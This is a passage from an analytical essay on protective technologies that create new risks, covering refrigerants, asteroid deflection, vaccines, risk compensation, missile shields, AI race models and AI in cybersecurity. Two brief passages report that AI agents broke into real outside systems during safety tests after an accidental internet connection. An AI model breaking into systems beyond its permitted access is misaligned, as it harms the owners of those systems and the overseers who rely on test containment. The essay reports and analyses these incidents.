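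Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite estimates that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. They also cite a climate benefit over two decades equal to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The climate benefit was not the purpose of the CFC treaty, which makes it a good example of the side benefits that Rascoff and Revesz want analysts to count.

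In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The commission also reports that emissions of HFCs, HCFCs and CFC feedstocks are higher than expected.

The latest replacements have drawbacks too. Many new cars use hydrofluoroolefins, which cause little warming because they break down within days, but they can leave behind an acid that persists in water. Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, which brings back the fire hazard that CFCs had removed, though each refrigerator contains only a small amount of the gas in a sealed system. Each replacement has so far solved the main problem of the one before, and the newer side effects were known, at least roughly, when manufacturers made the switch.

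### Asteroid deflection

If engineers can push a dangerous asteroid off a collision course, they can also push a harmless one onto one. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made this argument in 1994, in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*. Asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation rarely hit the Earth, and in the same year Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the chance at about 1 in 10,000 per century. In his book *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan asked whether it wasn't more likely that, within a century, the technology would fall into the hands of a dictator, a fanatic or careless technicians. If so, a deflection system would add more risk than it removed.

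Near misses are also much more common than impacts. The number of asteroids that pass within a given distance of the Earth's centre grows with the square of that distance. A system that can shift an asteroid's path by *s* Earth radii could therefore turn about (*s* + 1)² − 1 near misses into impacts for every asteroid that would have hit anyway. The table shows this ratio and the change in speed needed ten years before arrival. The calculations leave out the Earth's gravity and assume the asteroid drifts steadily off its old path.

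| Largest shift, in Earth radii | Near misses it could redirect, per natural impact | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 cm per second |
| 9 | 99 | 18 cm per second |
| 59 (a pass at about the Moon's distance) | about 3,600 | 1.2 m per second |

A defender never needs to shift an asteroid by much more than one Earth radius. A system with only that much power would give an attacker few opportunities to steer an asteroid into Earth, whereas one sixty times as powerful would give thousands. So the danger depends heavily on how much spare capacity the defenders build. But longer warning makes any system more powerful, because a small push has more time to take effect.

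Critics reply that an asteroid makes a poor weapon because it takes years to arrive, astronomers can watch it coming, and other countries might push it away again. A nuclear missile can destroy a city far more quickly and accurately. These replies are convincing for ordinary military purposes, but they are weaker when the attacker wants to kill everybody, and they don't address accidents. A push that is too weak might also transfer the risk by moving the point of impact from one country to another.

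In 1994, Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids first, and engineers to build a deflection system only if one was found. Surveys have since located nearly all the asteroids more than a kilometre across. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 for an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 for the next century, because none of the known asteroids is on course to hit. A permanent system for deflecting large asteroids would therefore be worth having only if the chance of misuse were far smaller than it needed to be in 1994. Ord thinks people are extremely unlikely to cause an impact, whether deliberately or by accident, but that this may still be a greater risk than a natural impact.

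NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The spacecraft had a mass of about 580 kilograms and hit at 6 kilometres per second. The collision shortened Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, about a seventh of the change needed in the first row of the table. An asteroid a kilometre across has roughly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second.

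The test therefore showed that hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft could help against asteroids able to destroy a city, many of which astronomers have yet to find. The method is much too weak to turn a very large asteroid into a weapon. Nuclear explosives could push much harder, so Sagan and Ostro's objection applies mainly to them. It is also hard to steer an asteroid precisely with a spacecraft impact. Tony Farnham and colleagues reported in 2025 that boulders thrown out by the collision carried a lot of momentum sideways. A defender who only needs the asteroid to miss can tolerate such errors more easily than an attacker who needs it to hit.

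### Vaccine platforms and self-spreading vaccines

A vaccine platform is a delivery method that developers can reuse for different diseases by changing only the disease-specific part. Platforms allowed developers to produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year, and they would be among the best defences against an engineered pathogen. Some platforms use a modified virus to carry the vaccine into the body. Research to improve these carriers adds to general knowledge about modifying viruses, and some of that knowledge could be misused.

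Some vaccine platforms have less potential for misuse than others. Messenger RNA vaccines deliver their instructions in tiny drops of fat, so researchers learn less about viruses by improving them. Funders can favour such platforms without giving up rapid vaccine development, at least for diseases against which the platforms work well. Choosing between platforms is much easier than deciding whether to fund vaccine research at all.

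Self-spreading vaccines for wild animals are also dangerous because the virus can change as it passes from animal to animal, and nobody can recall it. Sandberg suggests delivery without a virus, or using viruses whose modifications are not inherited. Vaccines can also be put in bait. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, which has eliminated fox rabies from most of western Europe. Bait is more expensive than a self-spreading vaccine because people have to keep distributing it, but this also means they can stop the vaccination.

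The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass to others, often protecting them too. But where too few people are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. From 2017 to 2024, strains descended from the vaccine paralysed more people each year than wild polio did, though wild polio had become so rare largely because of the vaccine. Researchers have developed a more stable version of the vaccine for one type of poliovirus, which keeps most of the benefit with less of the risk.

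### Which dangers people could have foreseen

AI safety tests recently became dangerous when combined with internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during these tests because a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet.

The cases differ in how much anyone would have needed to know to foresee the danger.

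| Case | What it combined with | What people could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Ultraviolet light and chlorine chemistry | That the gas would build up, but not what it would do |
| HFCs and warming | Rising demand for cooling | The warming, from research in the 1970s |
| Asteroid deflection | A hostile or careless operator | The danger itself, before anyone built a system |
| Virus-based vaccine platforms | Someone who wants to do harm | The general danger, but not which findings would matter |
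| Self-spreading vaccines | Evolution of the virus | That the virus could change and nobody could recall it |
| Tests of AI agents | An unintended internet connection | That a test environment might leak, but not when or where |

In most of these cases the danger followed from a defining feature of the technology, which is one of Sandberg's conditions for useful foresight. A technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also direct one toward it. A vaccine that spreads by itself is by definition hard to withdraw, and a test of hacking skills requires an AI agent that can hack. The threat to the ozone layer was the only one that people could not predict without basic science that did not exist when they adopted the technology, although the stability of CFCs was a clue.

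An analyst cannot check every combination of technologies, but can decide what to investigate by asking a few questions about each technology's defining features: whether it lasts a long time once released, whether it can spread by itself, and what happens if someone uses it for the opposite purpose. Asking in 1930 how long CFCs would last could have led someone to measure how much was building up, even though it would not have revealed the damage to ozone. Molina and Rowland might then have had their evidence years earlier.

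The same questions would also raise many false alarms, because plenty of stable substances are harmless and people can misuse most tools. Wiener advises studying a side effect only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies the cost and delay. By that standard, the fate of a gas that factories will produce for decades deserves more study than that of one used in a single laboratory.

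Foreseeing a danger doesn't settle whether to accept it. Governments had good reason to allow HFCs even though scientists knew they cause warming, because waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have prolonged the damage from CFCs. Governments could also correct the choice later, as they did in 2016. Deflecting an asteroid or releasing a self-spreading virus might be irreversible. Wiener points out that precautions against such extreme risks may themselves carry catastrophic risks, and Sagan and Ostro object to asteroid deflection for this reason.

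## Whether added safety leads people and rivals to take more risk

Refrigerants can damage the ozone layer however carefully people use them, but other protective technologies raise risk only if people respond by being less careful. Economists have argued for half a century about seat belts, the best-studied example.

### Why people take more risk when they are safer

A sensible driver speeds up until the time saved by going slightly faster is no longer worth the extra expected harm. If a seat belt makes crashes less harmful, the driver reaches that point at a higher speed.

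A simple model shows how far extra risk-taking can offset added safety. Suppose the first unit of a risky activity is worth 10 to the person doing it, and the value of further units falls steadily to zero at 10 units. If each unit brings an expected harm of *h*, the person stops after 10 − *h* units, and the total expected harm is *h* × (10 − *h*).

| Harm per unit | Units chosen | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
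| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

If a device cuts the harm per unit of activity from 4 to 2 but activity rises by a third, total harm falls by a third instead of a half, which is a partial offset. If harm per unit falls from 8 to 2 and activity quadruples, total harm is unchanged (full offset). If harm per unit falls from 8 to 6 and activity doubles, total harm rises by half (backfire).

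In this model, a small safety improvement backfires only if the danger was deterring people from more than half of what they would otherwise do. Few people would drive twice as fast if crashes were harmless, so faster driving would probably offset only part of the benefit of seat belts. Backfire is more plausible for activities people avoid mainly because they are dangerous.

In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, which implies that they would fully offset any added safety by taking more risk.

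### Seat belts

In 1966 the United States adopted its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices in all new vehicles. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual number of deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules seemed to have caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of driver deaths did not change. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) instead describes the result as fewer deaths inside cars offset by more deaths outside them. In both descriptions, the added harm fully offset the benefit of the rules. Peltzman was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a short book also published in 1975, where he found the evidence consistent with "some increase in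 driver risk-taking".

Critics attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. It also reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, a serious problem because his method relied on predicting what would have happened without the rules. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the benefit of the safety devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He still defends the basic theory and says his critics mostly dispute the size of the effect.

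A better test became possible when American states began requiring people to wear seat belts, starting with New York in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, using surveys of belt use. Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws, because people may be more likely to wear a belt where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11.

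Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. Belts do not protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts made drivers careless, more of these people should have died as belt use rose. They found no statistically significant increase in these deaths. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year, so if a law cut deaths inside cars by 5%, deaths outside them would have to rise by 35% to cancel the gain.

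Their results still don't rule out a partial offset. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, but the federal government expected 5,536. Riskier driving could explain some of the gap, because more frequent crashes would cancel part of the benefit of wearing a belt. The gap could also arise because cautious people are more likely to obey a new law, and belts save fewer lives among people who rarely crash.

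*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars, and most of the analyses found no effect on deaths among anyone else. There were a few exceptions. For example, when the researchers gave more weight to states with larger populations, deaths outside cars rose in most analyses after a state replaced a weak law with a strict one. This may reflect riskier driving, but a study that runs many analyses will find some effects by chance.

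In a recent review, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most studies in the field cannot measure risk compensation. Crash tests leave out the driver's decisions, and police reports cover only people who crashed. Suppose belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but people who wear them crash 20% more often. Deaths then fall by 40%, but a study of police reports would find a fall of 50%. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in comparisons between states, such as Cohen and Einav's, but these work only where a law or another outside event provides a suitable comparison.

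### Antilock brakes, airbags and racing cars

Some other devices seem to have changed behaviour more than seat belts did. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with antilock brakes to otherwise identical taxis without them. By Wilde's account, the two groups had almost the same accident rate. Drivers with antilock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, accidents fell, as one would expect if the drivers had been weighing costs against benefits.

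*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety improvements in Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found a similar result for ordinary motorists, whose riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

These results may partly reflect differences in skill. Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023), in *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, found apparent risk compensation in an online racing simulator, but it disappeared once they accounted for each driver's skill. However, nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so drivers have less reason to be careful. Maheshri and Winston make the same objection to controlled tests in general.

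The difference between seat belts and antilock brakes makes some sense. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they slow down and can use them to brake later, whereas a belt does nothing noticeable until there is a crash. Racing drivers, and to some extent taxi drivers, also gain more from speed than most people do.

### Naloxone

Naloxone is a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. By 2018 every American state had made it easier to get from pharmacies. Some people worried that drug users would take more opioids, or stronger ones, if an overdose was less likely to kill them.

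Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018) compared states that changed their naloxone access laws at different times. It reported more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall reduction in deaths. In the Midwest, it reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths, which would mean the laws backfired there. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept the main findings. But *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2019), by Rees, Sabia and colleagues, used data from 1999 to 2014 and found that the laws were associated with 9–11% fewer opioid deaths. It found no rise in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

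Emergency visits could rise even if people took no more risk. Someone who survives an overdose because of naloxone may go to hospital, and may return after another overdose. Both visits count as harm in the data, even though naloxone kept the person alive.

Overdose deaths are also hard to interpret, because fentanyl, a very strong opioid, reached different regions at different times. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose after states passed naloxone laws. These deaths also rose after measures to restrict prescriptions, and the study suggests that the policies led users to switch to illegal drugs.

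In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) argues that Doleac and Mukherjee used the wrong dates for some laws and drew invalid statistical inferences. After correcting these problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* also reports that studies of heroin users found no clear evidence of a large behavioural response. A likely reason is that naloxone causes sudden withdrawal, which users badly want to avoid, so they have little incentive to rely on being rescued.

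### Building behind levees

A levee keeps out ordinary floods but not the largest ones. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood protection encourages people to build on land that can still flood. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

Suppose a river flood does £10 million of damage in one year out of ten, so the average loss is £1 million a year. A levee reduces the chance of a flood to one in 100 each year. If nobody builds anything new, the average loss falls to £100,000 a year. If people build on the protected land until a flood would do £100 million of damage, the average loss is £1 million a year again. A town that could recover from a £10 million flood might not recover from a £100 million one, so the levee can make a ruinous flood more likely even when it reduces the average loss.

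Government policy can encourage such building. In the United States, owners with federally backed mortgages must normally buy flood insurance if their homes are in a high-risk area, but not if the homes are behind a levee that meets the federal standard. Owners behind these levees therefore pay less for the remaining flood risk than they otherwise would.

It is harder to say how much of the building results from the levee. Governments often build levees where towns are already growing, so some of the new houses would have been built anyway. The new residents gain from living near the river, although taxpayers elsewhere may pay for part of any flood damage.

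The case for backfire is weak for individual behaviour. The evidence on seat belts supports a partial offset at most, while the studies of antilock brakes, early airbags and Formula One suggest a full one. The 14% rise in opioid deaths was a direct estimate of backfire, but it came from one region, and later work disputes the method. Backfire is more plausible with levees, at least for rare disasters, because people can easily put ten times as much property on a flood plain, a much larger increase than drivers can make in their speed.

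### How a missile shield can weaken deterrence

Protection can also change what a rival does. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each deterred the other from attacking by keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. As Nielsen explains, many analysts thought it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation, and therefore more willing to strike first. Fear of a first strike might also have led the Soviet Union to act rashly.

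Even a poor shield could have this effect. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that can stop 80. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless, because 920 warheads get through. But if the side with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of the enemy's warheads, the enemy has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the shield would let only 20 of those through. The enemy might respond by building more missiles, or by preparing to launch them at the first sign of an attack, which makes an accidental war more likely.

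Supporters of missile defence reply that not every attack would be so large. The same shield could stop a single missile launched by accident, or a handful from a small nuclear power. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the American programme towards defending against such limited strikes. A shield that could stop only ten warheads would still be useful against them, and would let through 90 of the 100 surviving warheads in a retaliatory strike.

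The two arguments are compatible, because a small shield can protect against accidents without much weakening deterrence. But a rival can't be sure the shield will stay small. In 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences. That fits the critics' prediction, but it's weak evidence, since Russia might have wanted the weapons anyway.

### A race in which better safety raises the risk

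*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a mathematical model of two states racing to use a powerful new technology. In the model, better safety can lead both states to take larger risks.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each round, it either waits or uses a version of the technology, up to the most capable one it understands.

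- *Full risk* is the chance that a state causes a disaster when it uses the most capable version it can build.
- *Partial risk* is the smaller chance of disaster when it uses a version one level below that.
- *Performance* is how likely each version is to produce a result instead of simply failing. More capable versions fail less often.
- *Enmity* is how bad it is to lose the race, on a scale where winning costs 0 and a disaster costs each side 1.

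After each round that ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and wins without any risk of disaster.

If full risk falls, each use of a technology's most capable version becomes safer. But a state that had been using a weaker version may now switch to the most capable one, which puts pressure on its rival to do the same.

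The table applies the model to two states, both at the second level, using one set of values from the paper. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of simply failing. The stronger version has a 5% chance of failing, and a state that uses it acts before a rival with the weaker one. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up after a round. Where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues use the safest.

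| Full risk | Total risk of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Total risk of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 23% (both use the stronger version) |
| 18% | 19% (both use the stronger version) | 19% (both use the stronger version) |
| 6% | 6% (both use the stronger version) | 6% (both use the stronger version) |

With enmity at 0.3, a state that keeps the weaker version expects a loss of about 0.22, counting both disaster and defeat. If it switches to the stronger version while its rival doesn't, its expected loss is the full risk plus about 0.01. It therefore switches once full risk falls below about 21%. Lowering full risk from 22% to 18% crosses that point and more than doubles the total risk. To make the race safer than it was at the start, researchers would have to bring full risk below about 8%.

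With enmity at 0.6, both states are hostile enough to use the stronger version from the start, so better safety can't lead them to take more risk, and every improvement helps. Safety work is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are still holding back. Similarly, in the simple model of individual behaviour, added safety raises total harm only while danger is keeping people from most of the activity. Lower enmity never increases the total risk in the model, so reducing hostility is safer than making a small technical improvement.

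The jump in the table occurs partly because the states have few versions to choose from. With many versions between the weaker and the stronger one, a small safety improvement would probably lead to a smaller change in behaviour. The result also assumes that the improvement applies only to the most capable version. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the gains are large, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

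The model also predicts that a state slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level, if it hates losing and still has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has. A state far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Volunteers in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent did in the previous round. The experiment suggests that competition itself changes behaviour, though volunteers in a game have much less to lose than governments.

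The danger of a race also depends on how much the winner gains. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### Safeguards and the wider use of AI

Several of the same researchers built a related model of competition between AI companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before, because the companies have used the discovery to release more powerful systems.

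Modeling Cooperation considers a full offset possible, but says an increase in total risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In this model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins. As in the race between states, safety improvements help most if companies are already careless.

In both models, competition can cancel out a safety gain, but the models differ in how easily it could leave overall risk higher than before. Neither uses data on what AI companies have done. The paper on automated red teaming mentioned earlier only predicted that more reliable AI models would get more autonomy.

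Danger may have restrained rivals in military AI. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, such as killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. They worried that partial improvements in safety could persuade governments to deploy these weapons while substantial risks remained. If a weapon makes half as many mistakes per mission, but governments use it on five times as many missions, it will make two and a half times as many mistakes in total. Whether more people die also depends on what the weapon replaces, since human soldiers make mistakes too.

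Greater automation in cars could reduce risk compensation. Maheshri and Winston expect self-driving systems to prevent many accidents, partly because a passenger can't respond to better protection by speeding. Passengers will still choose when and where to travel, so they could take more trips in bad weather. But Maheshri and Winston think this won't matter much if the systems are good enough.

People often add safeguards so that they can use a technology more widely. A company may be making a sensible choice if it lets an AI agent do more work because the agent has become more reliable. It is more worrying if the company gets most of the benefit while other people bear most of the risk, as pedestrians do when drivers speed up.

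### What data would settle the question

Modern cars can record speed, distance and hard braking, including on trips without an accident. A manufacturer could use a software update to switch on a new safety feature for randomly chosen owners first, then compare their driving with that of other owners. The records would show risk compensation directly, so the manufacturer would not have to wait for enough fatal accidents to compare the groups. Researchers would still need accident data to find out whether any change in driving cancelled the feature's benefit.

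Researchers first need to agree on when each naloxone law took effect and what it changed. They could then count overdoses, including those that bystanders reverse without calling an ambulance, separately from deaths. If overdoses rise by 10% but the chance of dying from each falls by 30%, deaths fall by 23%, so the additional overdoses offset only part of the benefit. For levees, the most useful comparison would be between similar flood plains where a planned levee was built in one place and cancelled in another for reasons unrelated to expected growth.

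AI companies could run a similar trial with their agents. They could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen customers and record how many actions each customer lets the agent take without approval, what the agent can access, and how often something goes wrong. If incidents per action fall by 60% and unapproved actions double, total incidents fall by 20%. If unapproved actions triple instead, total incidents rise by 20%. The trial should also measure how serious the incidents are, because customers might use the extra safety to give the agent more dangerous tasks.

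A trial with customers would not show whether safeguards lead a company to release a more capable model. To help find out, the company could record, before testing a safeguard, which models it would release without that safeguard and what risk it would accept. Outside researchers could later compare this record with what the company and its competitors did. They would need records from many releases, since a company might change its plans because of a rival's new model rather than the safeguard.

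## Whether a general-purpose technology helps protection more than harm

When people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, they cancel part of its benefit. A general-purpose technology creates a further problem because people who want to do harm can use it too. Nobody can list all its future uses, but it may still be possible to measure whether it helps protection more than harm overall, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

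Suppose researchers examine a random sample of 100 inventions that use a new technology and judge that 60 of them reduce risk. If later inventions are similar, probably between 50% and 70% of them will reduce risk, even if no one can predict what they will be. But this share shows whether the technology helps more than it harms only if the effects are roughly similar in size. One invention in 1,000 might do more damage than all the others prevent, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time.

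### Clean and dirty energy

Patents offer one way to measure the balance. Each patent cites earlier ones, so a citation from a wind turbine patent to a machine-learning patent suggests that knowledge from AI helped improve wind turbines. *Essays on Trade, Competitiveness and Innovation in the Transition to Clean Technology* (Andres, 2024) includes a study by Andres, Eugenie Dugoua and Marion Dumas that uses such citations. They sorted inventions in transport and electricity into clean, dirty and "grey" ones, which roughly means cleaner ways of burning fossil fuels. They then compared how much each group cited patents in AI and in information and communication technology.

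Clean technologies absorbed more knowledge from both fields than dirty ones did. Energy firms that already knew a lot about AI were also more likely to use it in their energy inventions, so the balance could change if oil companies hired more AI specialists.

A larger share of citations doesn't always mean a larger total. Suppose 4% of citations in clean patents and 2% of those in dirty patents go to AI, but the dirty patents contain three times as many citations. More AI knowledge then flows into dirty technology overall, although each clean invention relies on it more.

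Patents are also an incomplete record of how AI is used. An oil company that uses AI to choose where to drill may never patent its method, and patent examiners add some citations to work the inventor had never read. Patents also don't show how many people use an invention or how much electricity AI consumes. The study is therefore good evidence about where inventors apply AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI lowers emissions.

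Knowledge also moves directly between dirty and clean technologies. Companies that drill for geothermal heat now use directional drilling and fracking, which the oil and gas industry developed. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) also gives the example of Tesla's first prototype, which engineers made by replacing a car's combustion engine with batteries.

Such exchanges of knowledge tend to favour whichever technology is behind. Suppose a dirty technology is built on 100 units of knowledge and a clean one on 10, and each can use 5% of the other's. The clean technology gains 5 units, or 50%, while the dirty one gains half a unit, or 0.5%. However, the leading technology has a larger market, which makes research on it more profitable. Donald built a model of economic growth to find out which effect is stronger, and used citations between US patents to estimate how much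 each technology draws on knowledge from the others.

He found that the exchange of knowledge is strong enough to stop fossil fuels from permanently keeping their lead in American transport and electricity. The model also reproduced the growing market share of clean technology in the 2010s. Without the exchange of knowledge, it wrongly predicted that dirty technology would become more entrenched.

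But the change is slow. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 together with subsidies for clean innovation equivalent to a 30% tax credit. In the long run, these policies nearly doubled the quality of clean technology relative to dirty technology. Half of the improvement took 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same percentage each year, only about 15% of the improvement in transport and 13% in electricity would occur within 20 years.

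Donald's results complicate the policy of slowing risk-increasing technologies. If inventors of clean technology can use what inventors of dirty technology learn, research on drilling may eventually help to replace oil. The best policy in his model therefore gives clean research only moderate extra support once polluters pay the full cost of their emissions. If polluters pay nothing, the economy can decarbonise only by stopping research on dirty technology, which also slows growth. Subsidies for clean research cut emissions slowly in that case, partly because better technology enlarges the economy and so increases its energy use.

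But a new kind of weapon has the same advantage of being behind as clean technologies do, because it also starts with little knowledge of its own and can borrow from established fields. So the energy studies give no general reason to expect a broad technology to favour protection.

### Finding flaws in software

In computer security, the same AI model can help an attacker find a flaw and break in, or help a defender find the same flaw and fix it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that wide access to such models favours defenders, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before anyone else sees it.

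Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain. In his view, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional methods, so better tools add little to what it can do. For several years, criminals have had AI that can help them deceive people, but it has not transformed their operations. Restrictions would also do little to stop them, because the best models with published parameters are only a few months behind the closed ones. Attackers can remove the safeguards from those models and run them where no company monitors their use.

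Older figures on patching give some support to the claim that attackers have less left to gain. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws attackers were known to be using.

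In a simple model where attacks start *a* days after a patch comes out, and half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every *h* days, the average system is open to attack for about 1.44 × *h* × 0.5^(*a*/*h*) days.

| Attacks start after | Half of remaining systems patched every | Average time open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 55 days | 36 days |
| 5 days | 55 days | 75 days |
| 0 days | 55 days | 79 days |
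| 0 days | 10 days | 14 days |

Exposure roughly doubled between the first two rows because attacks became faster. Further increases in attack speed could add only four more days of exposure, but defenders would remove most of the exposure by patching every system much sooner, even if attacks were immediate.

However, the calculation covers one flaw at a time. The main public catalogue gained about 40,000 flaws in 2024, and AI is now finding more. If AI doubles the number of flaws and the same staff therefore take twice as long to install each patch, total exposure to immediate attacks quadruples. Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can also repair them. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was worse at creating patches than at exploiting flaws. A patch also alerts attackers to the flaw it fixes, and Google reported in November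 2026 that attackers were using AI to take advantage of this.

Saxe published his argument in July 2026, before that autumn's urgent alerts about flaws in the programming languages PHP and Java. He also considers only attacks that people direct, but that year AI agents broke into outside systems during tests without a person directing the attacks.

### Giving defenders a head start

The main alternative is to give defenders a new model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic shared its model Mythos with a small group of companies, including Amazon, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws. Miller (2026) reports in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* that a few unauthorised users gained access anyway. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic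 and others signed an open letter in August that urged organisations to use this "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

The benefit of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. If they have 90 days and fix half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, about a third are still open when attackers get the model. If they fix half every 15 days, fewer than 2% are still open.

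It also matters whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers will find later. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws, the company fixes some of them during the head start, and an attacker then has a 90% chance of finding each remaining flaw. The table assumes that the company misses flaws at random.

| Share of flaws the company fixes first | Flaws the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
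|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 9% |

An attacker who needs only one flaw still has better than even odds against a company that has fixed 99% of its flaws. The company's odds improve if both sides use the same model and it tends to find the same flaws, because the company will then have fixed most of the flaws the attacker could find. In practice, an attacker often needs several flaws in a row, and the company can limit what an intruder reaches.

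If large companies get access to a model first, a hospital that runs old software benefits only after its suppliers have issued patches and its staff have installed them. Wide access could help smaller organisations sooner, at least those with someone who can use the model.

Saxe and the supporters of a head start disagree less than they might seem to. He wants companies to monitor users of their closed models and block abuse, and a head start can be short. If rival models catch up within a few months, restricting access can't protect anyone for much longer. The argument for restricting access is therefore strongest when defenders have a definite list of repairs and can finish it before those models catch up.

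Governments have begun to influence these decisions. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", to allow time to assess its capabilities. It released the model to the public on 9 July 2026, as AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim argues that the government can't keep improvising when it decides who gets access to dangerous capabilities. A settled procedure would at least let defenders know how long their head start will last.

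### The outages of November 2026

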